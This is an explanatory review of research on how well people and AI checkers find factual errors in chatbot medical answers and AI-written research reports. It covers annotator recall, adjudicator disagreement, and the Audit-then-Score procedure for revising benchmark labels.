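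Longer texts take longer to check. A ChatGPT biography in the FActScore study had about 35 atomic facts. At the speeds Si and colleagues measured, checking them all would take nearly an hour and a half with passages and about 35 minutes with explanations. Atomic facts about one person should be quicker to check than claims designed to fool people, but the pay for those biographies covered 16 minutes at most. Annotators with so little time have a strong incentive to accept a verdict they are given.

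Errors are also rarer in most long answers than in these experiments, where half of the short claims and half of the medical responses were wrong. An annotator who has just seen 30 correct verdicts may not look closely at the next one. This seems likely to make over-reliance worse, but none of these studies tested it.

As a precaution, researchers can withhold the model's opinion until annotators have labelled the text, as *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* does. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. If researchers save the first labels, they can also see which ones annotators change because of the model and check the evidence for those changes.

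## Medical answers: what first-pass annotators miss and adjudicators dispute

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators label a set of chatbot answers to medical questions before showing them a model's opinion. They then had GPT-5 look for further errors and paid doctors and fact-checkers to rule on the disputed passages. Judged by those rulings, a typical first-pass annotator found only about one error in five. But the doctors and fact-checkers also often disagreed with one another, so their rulings are an unreliable standard.

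### Who labelled the answers

The dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 answers to questions about childhood infections and cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestive system. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 wrote 401 of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 from prompts designed to make it include a factual error, so the dataset can't show how often chatbots make factual errors without such prompts.

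The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. A section is the text between two line breaks, such as a bullet point or a full paragraph, and the average answer has eight. Students and AI researchers had to find at least one source per answer, while medical professionals could rely on what they knew. All annotators were told to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate. A section counted as wrong if the annotator marked a factual error in it or thought it conveyed the wrong degree of certainty, risk or urgency.

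GPT-5 then judged each section that contained a claim and gave a short reason for its verdict. It was told in the prompt that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudication, nearly all because of a disagreement.

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed with each other | 402 |
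| Only GPT-5 found an error | 389 |
| The prompt had asked for an error, but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 found one | 35 |
| First-pass annotators found an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Both kinds of adjudicator came from Prolific, a platform for hiring research participants. The 21 medical experts belonged to its pool of verified general practitioners, earned $130 an hour and answered from their existing knowledge. The 156 fact-checkers, who had passed a skills test and earned $30 an hour, had to look for a trusted source and paste in the passage that best supported their verdict.

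Most sections had one adjudicator of each kind. Adjudicators read the comments that annotators or GPT-5 had written about a section, but didn't know which came from GPT-5.

### What the first pass missed

At least two annotators labelled each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15 because they rarely marked errors. When at least one member of a pair marked an error, both did so only 13% of the time. All of a section's annotators agreed on 1,339 sections, and they marked just six of those as wrong.

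To measure annotator recall, Cecil and Freedman used the adjudicators' rulings as reference labels for the disputed sections and the unanimous first-pass labels for the rest. An individual annotator found only 21% of the errors according to the medical experts and 20% according to the fact-checkers. Annotators raised fairly few false alarms, with the medical experts upholding 87% of their marks and the fact-checkers upholding 75%.

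If three annotators worked independently and each found 21% of the errors, a majority vote would keep only about 11% of the errors, while keeping every error that any of them marked would raise recall to about 51%. The two figures would be closer if some errors were easier to spot than others.

Recall was low in all three groups of annotators.

| First-pass group | Recall, medical experts' rulings | Recall, fact-checkers' rulings |
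|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 23% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% |

Surprisingly, the medical professionals came last, but this doesn't show that medical training makes people worse at finding errors. The groups labelled different, non-random sets of sections. The medical professionals were also the only ones who didn't have to look anything up, and a doctor working from memory may well miss a wrong detail in otherwise sensible advice. The AI researchers were working on a related project, so they may have known better what kinds of mistakes chatbots make. A fair comparison would give all three groups the same answers and the same search requirement.

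### Medical experts and fact-checkers

Two adjudicators of the same kind judged some of the sections, and comparing their rulings shows how far a single ruling can be trusted. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts above them.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with two rulings | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Both found no error | 2 | 19 |
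| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Alpha | 0.05 | about 0.15 |
| One found an error, given that the other had | 89% | 78% |
| One found an error, given that the other had not | 85% | 63% |

The medical experts agreed 81% of the time, but they found errors in so many sections that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Knowing that one expert had cleared a section was therefore almost no help in predicting what another would decide. The fact-checkers agreed less often, but one fact-checker's ruling predicted another's somewhat better. Both alphas are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the medical experts' alpha runs from −0.12 to 0.27.

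Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the 834 sections, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.18. When they disagreed, the medical expert was about twice as likely as the fact-checker to have seen an error.

One dispute concerned a chatbot's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The medical expert accepted this as a possible complication. The fact-checker searched major clinics' websites, found a Johns Hopkins page that listed other complications, and concluded that the chatbot had made this one up. A failed search is weak evidence against an uncommon symptom, though it is good evidence that a cited study doesn't exist. About 9% of the fact-checkers' verdicts on sections relied on missing evidence in this way.

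Adjudicators could also agree on a label while disagreeing about the facts. In an answer about a 14-year-old with cystic fibrosis, the chatbot said that the disease typically requires 200% to 300% of normal calories. The fact-checker found a children's hospital handout that put the increase at 30% to 50% for many teenagers, but the medical expert thought that many children do need two to three times the usual amount. Both still ruled that the section contained a major error because it had other faults, such as describing a drink marketed to people with diabetes as a formula for cystic fibrosis, so their rulings count as agreement in the data.

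Giving everyone the same evidence might not settle such disputes. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same five claims using the same research abstracts, and agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. With so few claims, the result may not apply widely. Physicians also disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench, a large collection of medical conversations for testing models, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). They were judging whether a response met a given criterion, which can be more subjective than whether it contains an error.

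Agreement in medicine isn't always this poor. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.51 for clinicians judging the factuality of 972 statements written by models. Those clinicians judged every statement in the answers, whereas the adjudicators in MDHJudgments mainly saw sections that had already caused disagreement. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they don't know how well adjudicators would agree on a random sample.

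### The same detector at 2% and 90%

The choice of reference labels greatly changes how good GPT-5 looks as an error detector. The table scores the same GPT-5 verdicts in three ways. Precision is the share of GPT-5's flags that are errors according to the reference labels.

| Reference labels | Sections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass labels only | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
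| With medical experts' rulings added | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' rulings added | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

In the first row, GPT-5 found five of the six unanimous errors, a recall of 83%. Its precision and F1 score imply that it also flagged between 210 and 275 sections that every annotator had cleared. Under the first-pass labels, these are all false alarms, and a developer would probably have abandoned the detector, but the adjudicators upheld most of the flags.

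Few researchers would count only unanimous labels as errors, so 2% is an unusually harsh starting point. But GPT-5 would still have looked poor if a single annotator's mark were enough. No annotator had marked 389 of the 592 adjudicated sections it flagged, so its precision would have been only about 34%.

The 90% is too high, however, because GPT-5 helped choose the sections on which Cecil and Freedman scored it. Every error that only GPT-5 reported went to an adjudicator, who could add it to the reference labels. If a different detector reports an error in a section that nobody had questioned, the report counts as a false alarm without review.

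To measure how much GPT-5 had gained from helping to choose the sections, Cecil and Freedman ran the same prompt nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and scored the new verdicts against the existing labels. Against the medical experts' rulings, GPT-5 had a median precision of 82% and a median recall of 67%, while Gemini had 83% and 59%. Helping to choose the sections had therefore raised GPT-5's precision by about eight points and its recall by about four. The new runs' real precision is probably higher than measured, since some of the unreviewed flags must be correct. Even Gemini, which had no part in building the labels, found nearly three times as many errors as a typical annotator.

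GPT-5 couldn't have replaced the annotators, since it also missed errors that they caught. Medical experts found errors in 71% of the 242 adjudicated sections that GPT-5 had cleared, and fact-checkers found errors in 48%. Most of these sections had been marked by at least one annotator.

The same comparison suggests that the medical experts were fairly quick to find fault. They rejected 90% of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged, only 19 points more than the sections it had not flagged. The fact-checkers rejected 87% of the flagged sections, 39 points more than the unflagged ones. Cecil and Freedman suggest that GPT-5's judgements are closer to a check against published sources than to clinical judgement. Alternatively, the fact-checkers may have read GPT-5's comments and then searched for something to confirm them.

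### How the instructions added errors

Adjudicators worked under different rules from the first-pass annotators, and several of those rules made verdicts of error more likely. The medical experts first judged whether the section contained an error, and 65% of these initial verdicts were that it did. Experts who found no error, or who couldn't tell without research, then read the comments and answered a second question, which asked them to assume the comments were correct. This changed another 20% of all verdicts to error. Experts who had already found an error didn't get the second question, so the comments could easily add verdicts of error but were unlikely to remove any.

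Sometimes GPT-5's comment was a useful reminder. One chatbot answer listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The medical expert saw nothing wrong until reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically doesn't cause them. The expert then wrote "I was initially wrong" and changed the verdict to a major error.

But an expert who followed the instruction would have accepted a false comment too. The problem is clearest in the 12% of verdicts where the expert had said that judging the section would take research. The expert did no research, yet all but two of these sections ended up with an error label, which in effect records what an annotator or GPT-5 had claimed.

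The adjudicators also counted more kinds of problems as errors. First-pass annotators didn't have to verify citations, although some did, but the instructions for medical experts gave a reference to a non-existent publication as an example of a minor error. Medical experts commented on citations in 21% of the sections they rejected, and on missing information, which was not an error under the first-pass rules, in 22%.

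A rough calculation shows how far these differences could explain the annotators' low recall. Leaving out the errors that medical experts accepted only after reading the comments would shrink the total by about a quarter and raise recall from 21% to at most 27%. Leaving out every section with a comment about citations or missing information would raise it to at most 37%. Doing both could raise it to about 63%, but only if the two groups didn't overlap and the annotators had found none of the errors in either. Many of the annotators' own comments were about citations, so the real effect must be much smaller.

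In 35% of their initial verdicts, medical experts said the section contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. In each of those sections, at least one annotator or GPT-5 had missed the error.

The annotators' true recall may be even lower, because no adjudicator reviewed the more than a thousand sections that the annotators and GPT-5 had all cleared. Mixing a random sample of these in with the disputed sections would have shown how often adjudicators find errors in cleared sections.

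### Whole answers and their sections

Annotators rated each answer as a whole, from 1 (contains false or misleading statements) to 3 (accurate), before they looked at individual sections. Answers with a larger share of faulty sections tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.39, so the share of faulty sections accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ratings.

Most answers with three or more sections and a perfect average rating had at least one faulty section, and in several of them more than half the sections were faulty. For one- and two-section answers in which every section was faulty, the most common rating was still "accurate".

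The correlation reflects who did the judging, and it may also reflect a tendency to overlook details when judging a whole answer. First-pass annotators gave the ratings, while adjudicators marked most of the errors recorded in the section labels. An annotator who misses four errors in five will give a faulty answer a high rating whether judging the whole answer or each of its parts. Comparing each annotator's rating with the same person's section marks would separate the two effects.

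Several features of the data would weaken the correlation in any case. Low ratings were rare, which leaves little variation to explain. The ratings were noisy, with an alpha of 0.16. A wrong citation and a dangerous recommendation count equally in the share of faulty sections, though a sensible reader would consider the recommendation worse. A single minor error also makes half of a two-section answer count as faulty.

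Judging sections instead of whole answers did not make annotators more consistent here. Alpha was 0.15 for sections and about the same for whole answers. For summaries, by contrast, Krishna and colleagues found that scores varied less when annotators judged clauses. A section can be a whole paragraph with several claims, and the annotator has no document at hand that contains the evidence for them.

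### Two re-examinations of MedExpert

Cecil and Freedman also tested whether annotators had missed errors in another medical dataset. In *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) collected 540 questions and chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and had clinicians in those specialties label them. Cecil and Freedman ran their GPT-5 judge on the answers and sent medical experts 124 sections where it disagreed with the published labels.

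| | Sections reviewed | Medical experts found an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 found an error, MedExpert did not | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| MedExpert recorded an error, GPT-5 did not | 59 | 32 (54%) |

One of the 51 errors was the claim that a woman's feet go in stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb through the abdomen. The reviewer called this error minor. Another was the claim that mild bleeding after the procedure is normal, which the reviewer called major because bleeding can be a warning sign.

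The 78% applies only to sections that GPT-5 had flagged, so it doesn't show how many errors MedExpert missed overall. With 65 sections, its margin of error is about ten points either way. The reviewers were general practitioners overruling specialists, and they again read comments and applied the wider definition of error. Cecil and Freedman say the check should not count as an audit of MedExpert under its original definition of error.

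A separate re-examination instead overturned most of the marked errors. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) had five clinicians from the two specialties review all 225 sentences marked as factually wrong in MedExpert. The clinicians upheld only 86 (38%). They reclassified 68 of the other 139 as omissions or general comments, so about half of the reversals depended on what counts as a factual error. They removed the error label from the remaining 71.

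The medical experts hired by Cecil and Freedman upheld 54% of the MedExpert errors in their sample, all of which GPT-5 had missed. One would expect such errors to be upheld less often than the full set, but they were upheld more often. This may be partly because the reviewers in each study leaned towards the opinion they were shown. Cecil and Freedman's reviewers saw a comment alleging an error, while Huang and colleagues' reviewers saw votes and reasoning from six language models that had checked the claims. Most of those votes were probably in the chatbot's favour, because in the published tests the models found only 8% to 35% of the errors that the clinicians kept.

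The automatic checker that Huang and colleagues tested most closely uses GPT-5.4 to compare claims with retrieved medical texts. It found 17% of the errors in the original labels and 26% of those that the clinicians kept after relabelling. On the full dataset, its F1 score of about 0.08 implies a precision of roughly 6%. Huang and colleagues attribute the low precision to the rarity of errors among MedExpert's roughly 10,000 sentences, but their clinicians reviewed only sentences already marked as wrong. If the original labels missed as many errors as the other check suggests, some of GPT-5.4's apparent false alarms could be correct. Neither study had anyone review them.

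## Research reports: specialists as labellers and as auditors

Unlike the medical adjudicators, who judged answers to other people's questions, the specialists in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checked text on questions they had set themselves. They checked deep research reports, which are long literature surveys that an AI system writes after searching the web. The specialists still accepted many errors that the researchers had planted, but they caught far more once a model disputed their labels and showed its evidence.

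### Specialists in their own fields

The test set contains 621 sentences from 15 reports in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. The annotators were PhD students who had published first-author papers and reviewed for journals or conferences in their area. Each student wrote six questions, put them to systems from OpenAI and Google and one built on an open model, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. With three reports per student, there seem to have been only five students.

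Huang and colleagues chose students because, in a pilot, more senior researchers were often less attuned to fine details. In the same pilot, an annotator who studied reinforcement learning for language models was often slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, and vice versa. Second annotators from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. The main study therefore used one specialist per report, so it has no agreement score between annotators.

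The students judged each sentence against the published literature, regardless of what the report cited. They labelled a sentence "supported" if sources backed every part of it and no equally credible source contradicted any part. They labelled all other sentences "contradictory" or "inconclusive", and the researchers later merged these two labels into "unsupported".

A single error is enough to fail a sentence. For example, one report describes several datasets as testing multi-hop questions, which require combining several pieces of information. The sentence fails because one of the datasets, Natural Questions, has mostly single-step questions. "Unsupported" also covers more than factual errors. For instance, a claim that reinforcement learning is the most promising approach to scheduling under changing conditions was inconclusive because no review had established it.

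A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. The researchers therefore sampled about 40 sentences per report, favouring those central to the report's argument and those an automatic checker had rejected.

### How the known-answer items were made

The 621 sentences included 143 known-answer items. The researchers created 120 of these by introducing an error into a sentence from a report. They based the errors on mistakes they had seen research systems make when collecting evidence, analysing it or generalising from it.

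| Stage | Original sentence | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Credits one finding about resistance genes in soil to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two papers |
| Analysis | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalisation | Perseverance was among the factors linked to better listening scores | Perseverance was the primary factor |

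This method needs little expertise, because the researchers only have to confirm that the edit made the sentence wrong. Showing that an unedited sentence is entirely right is much harder. For the other 23 items, they chose sentences that made a narrow claim, such as a single statistic, and cited a source for it. A language model checked that each source supported its sentence, and a person then confirmed this.

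That is a slightly different standard from the one the students applied, since a sentence can match its source and still conflict with better evidence elsewhere. The difference doesn't seem to have mattered much. About a month after the main work, the researchers revealed the items and how they had made them, and the students agreed with 99.3% of the known answers. Seeing the edit makes it easy to agree, but students could have objected if they thought the original sentence was wrong or the edited one was right.

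The students knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

### What 60.8% accuracy means

Working alone, the students correctly labelled 87 of the 143 known-answer items (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence. Marking every item "unsupported" would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors.

The low score must therefore come largely from accepting errors. The students made 56 mistakes, of which at most 23 were rejections of supported sentences. They accepted between 33 and 56 planted errors, so their annotator recall was between 53% and 73%.

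The 60.8% does not estimate how often the students label an ordinary sentence correctly. Of the test sentences without a planted error, 27% ended up with the label "unsupported". The table shows three ways the students could have got 87 items right, and what each would mean for a set of sentences of which 27% are unsupported.

| Supported items accepted (of 23) | Planted errors caught (of 120) | Accuracy if 27% of sentences are unsupported |
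|---|---|---|
| 23 | 64 (53%) | 87% |
| 18 | 69 (58%) | 73% |
| 12 | 75 (63%) | 55% |

The paper doesn't break the score down by type of item, so any of these rows could be right. Its phrase "the 60% ceiling" suggests a general limit on expert accuracy, which a set of mostly planted errors can't establish. Even the 27% is not a typical rate for research reports, because the sample over-represented sentences that a checker had rejected.

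Natural errors may also be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. In one natural error, a report cites a company press release for the claim that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The release doesn't mention the trial, so anyone who opens it can see the problem. The planted error in the sentence about perseverance changes only the strength of the conclusion and still cites the right study, so an annotator has to read the findings closely to catch it.

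Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Building the dataset took more than 400 hours of expert work, including in-house work on another 323 sentences about computer science. If all the sentences took equally long, the first label for each took about 17 minutes. That is over 30 times as long as annotators were paid to spend on each fact in the FActScore biographies, but still too short for a claim that takes hours to check.

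### Audit-then-Score

The researchers' remedy is a procedure called Audit-then-Score. It starts with the specialists' labels and treats them as open to revision:

1. A model, called the challenger, labels every sentence and gives its reasons.
2. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence.
3. An auditor compares the model's case with the case for the current label and accepts the stronger one.
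4. The benchmark takes on the accepted changes, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

The students audited three challengers in turn. The first was SmolAgents, an existing system that searches websites before answering. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries, and searches again if it still doesn't have enough evidence.

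| Round | Challenger | Accuracy on known-answer items | Sentences needing work | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the second audit's accuracy as 86%, a difference of one item. The gain in the last round is modest but probably real. Repeatedly resampling the 15 reports gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points for the gain.

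The workload fell partly because there were fewer disputes and partly because each took less time. Based on the time shares in the table, auditing a sentence took a little over half as long as labelling it originally in the first audit, and under a third as long in the later audits. The first audit had so many disputes partly because its challenger, SmolAgents with GPT-4.1, was also the checker that had helped choose the sentences, so the sample contained many sentences that it would reject.

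The researchers replayed the process as if the students had audited only a random share of the disputes in each round. Final accuracy was 89.5% with three quarters audited, which is close to the actual result, and 76.2% with one quarter audited.

### Correct and incorrect challenges

The researchers also report how students responded when the challenger was right and when it was wrong. They don't say which round the figures cover, but the totals fit only the first audit. Converted from percentages into items, they are:

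| | Student's final label right | Student's final label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model was right at first (40) | 32 | 8 |
| Only the student was right at first (23) | 19 | 4 |
| Both were right (64) | 64 | 0 |
| Both were wrong (16) | 0 | 16 |

Students accepted 80% of the correct challenges (22.4 of 28.0 percentage points) and were misled by 17% of the incorrect ones (2.8 of 16.1). Because there were 23 incorrect challenges, the rate at which students were misled could plausibly be from 5% to 39%. Still, the students over-relied on the model less than one might expect from the experiments with ChatGPT's explanations. They knew the subject and had committed to a label before they saw the model's opinion, and the instructions warned them that both they and the model could be wrong.

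The students' own judgement improved accuracy. The model alone was right on 104 items (73%) and the students alone on 87, but after the audit the students were right on 115. They chose the right label in 81% of the 63 disputes, compared with the 63% they would have got right by always siding with the model.

Auditing disagreements can't fix the errors in the bottom row. The student and the model gave the same label to 80 items, and 16 of those labels (20%) were wrong. The audit of SAFE couldn't measure this share. The share would probably be lower for ordinary sentences, which contain fewer errors to overlook.

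If the student and the model had made mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on about 15 items, close to the 16 observed. A model whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's is a useful challenger, and a stronger one can prompt the annotator to review labels that were already settled. The final accuracy of 90.9% means 130 items were correct, but the students could have reached only 127 without correcting any of the 16 shared mistakes, so later challengers must have exposed at least three of them.

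### Do people audit better than they label?

Huang and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that experts are better auditors than one-shot labellers. In Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, members of the team explain that a labeller has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement from scratch, whereas an auditor compares two concrete cases.

This is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. As auditors, the students had documents and arguments that they hadn't found when working alone, and each challenger was stronger than the last. They were also returning to sentences they had already studied. Over the three audits, they spent about half as much time again as they had on the first labels. People with no help also improved between rounds in the DeepMind experiments, so some of the gain here could come from practice and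 from reconsidering earlier answers.

When the first challenger objected to a label on a known-answer item, that label was wrong 63% of the time. A student told only that someone had objected would therefore have had good reason to check the label again.

Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise with models as auditors, each judging between its own answer and another model's. The combined labels were more accurate than the audited model's, and it made little difference whether the weaker model audited the stronger one or the reverse. They infer that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. If the same is true of people, the students improved mainly because the models had found better evidence, and less because the students were auditing instead of labelling.

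To isolate the effect of the auditing role, researchers could randomly split specialists into three groups after the first labels. One group would recheck its labels with no help, another would recheck them with the challenger's documents but not its verdict, and the third would audit as before. The difference between the last two groups would measure what comparing two arguments adds. Until someone runs such a test, the safest conclusion is that specialists label much more accurately with a second look and a good model's evidence than they did alone.

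### Scoring a model on labels it helped to change

Like the audit by Nahum and colleagues, Audit-then-Score rechecks only disputed labels, so it can raise a challenger's score but never lower it.

This complicates the paper's comparison of checkers, which uses the labels from after the third audit.

| Checker | Accuracy on the 621 sentences | Took part in the audits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | Third |
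| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | Second |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | No |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | First |
| SAFE | 55.9% | No |

The students had read DeepFact-Eval's arguments in two rounds and adopted some of them. GPT-Researcher, another system that searches before answering, was not used to dispute any labels. In the medical study, helping to choose the disputed sections raised GPT-5's precision by about eight points. DeepFact-Eval's lead of at least 14 points is probably too large to be explained by a similar advantage, and SmolAgents scored poorly despite taking part, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

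A checker that accepted every sentence would score higher than SAFE, because about 59% of the sentences are supported. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported sentences, presumably because the search snippets it uses rarely contain all the evidence for a sentence about several papers. The researchers also treated SAFE as rejecting a sentence if it rejected any fact in it.

They plan to keep revising the labels, mostly with models as auditors. They will record the changes in each version so that researchers can rescore old results on new labels. They will use known-answer items as a regular check, and specialists will audit the labels again once the changes exceed 5% of the total. This should limit drift towards one model's way of arguing. However, a new checker can trigger an audit only if it beats the current labels on the known-answer items, so a checker that is less accurate overall can't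 trigger one even for particular sentences where it is right and the labels are wrong.

Combining judges is another possible safeguard. The researchers tried changing a label only when the student and a model acting as auditor both agreed, which blocked good changes as well as bad ones. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second audit but fell slightly, from 90.9% to 90.2%, in the third.

### Disputed labels in three older datasets

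The researchers then tested DeepFact-Eval on three existing datasets and had people review the cases where it disagreed with the published labels. They conclude that many of these disagreements come from problems with the labels rather than mistakes by the checker. The evidence for this is much stronger for some datasets than for others.

| | SciFact | Factcheck-Bench | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
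| Items tested | 188 | 200 | 200 |
| Disagreements | 29 | 36 | 90 |
| Reviewers | Experts in the closest field | The paper's authors | Experts in the closest field |
| Blinded review | 17 of the 29 | Unclear | 30 of the 90 |

SciFact contains scientific claims labelled against paper abstracts. In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the reviewers decided that the abstract didn't justify the published label. One claim is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. According to the abstract, common variants of the gene had no convincing link to the disease, but a rare variant was more frequent among patients.

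For the other 17, experts compared SciFact's explanation with DeepFact-Eval's without knowing which was which. They slightly favoured the original labels, preferring them in six cases and the checker's in four, and couldn't decide on seven. The paper nonetheless estimates that the checker's accuracy rises from 84.6% to 94.7%, by counting all 12 mismatched abstracts in the checker's favour and assuming that it would win 40% of the 17 blinded cases, including the undecided ones. If only the four blinded wins are added, accuracy rises to 86.7%.

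Some of these disputes also arise because the two sides used different evidence. SciFact includes the claim that current or past use of ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supports it, but DeepFact-Eval cited newer research that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease over longer periods. The original annotator could have lost this dispute despite following the rules perfectly.

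Factcheck-Bench contains claims from models' answers to general questions. The researchers judged that 32 of the checker's 36 disagreements with the labels probably came from faulty or ambiguous labels. For example, the claim that an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy was labelled false. The paper describes this review as blinded in its methods section but as a manual inspection in its results section. Changing all 32 labels would raise the checker's accuracy from 82% to 98%, but the paper reports 93%, which corresponds to 22 changes. The other ten claims may have been too ambiguous to relabel, such as the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable".

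*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant of the three, because its annotators were also specialists judging answers to their own questions. The 484 annotators, from 32 fields, wrote 2,177 questions, then evaluated and improved models' answers. They rated each sentence on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect".

DeepFact took 100 sentences from each end of the scale, in four fields where the researchers could find experts. Its checker disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels. The researchers set aside 14 of these 90 sentences as impossible to verify, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question. Experts then relabelled 30 of the remaining 76 without seeing the original label or the checker's verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28.

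If that rate held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 labels would be wrong, even though the original experts had been certain of them. This proportion can't be applied to ExpertQA as a whole, because half the sample came from sentences marked "definitely incorrect", which are probably much rarer in the full dataset. The estimate of 71 may also be too low, because nobody rechecked the 110 labels that the checker had accepted.

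The blinding is a strength, but the new labels may not always be better. The reviewers could use language models as well as search engines, so some of their agreement with the checker may reflect help from similar models. They were also experts in the closest available field, and they overruled people who had written the questions. In the DeepFact pilot, even a small mismatch between an annotator's specialty and the topic led to more errors. ExpertQA has no written explanation for each label, so the original experts' reasons are lost. DeepFact-Bench publishes a reason with every label, which will make later disputes easier to judge.

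### Checking a report against its own notes

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a later study of research reports, gives annotators a much narrower task. They judge whether a sentence is faithful to the material the AI system used to write the report, and whether its citations are correct. That material consists of a plan, short notes from the parts of the system that did the research, and a numbered list of the web addresses they had verified. Under the instructions, annotators don't need to open any links.

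Each research note is about a page long, so an annotator can read all the permitted evidence and doesn't have to know the literature. The labels can also help show where a mistake entered the report. If "among the factors" in a note becomes "the primary factor" in the report, the mistake arose when the report was written.

But if the note already says "the primary factor", the annotator has to accept the sentence. Someone would need to compare the note with the original paper to find the error, as the specialists in DeepFact were supposed to do. Researchers could combine the two methods by having general annotators compare the report with the notes, leaving specialists free to check the notes against the literature.
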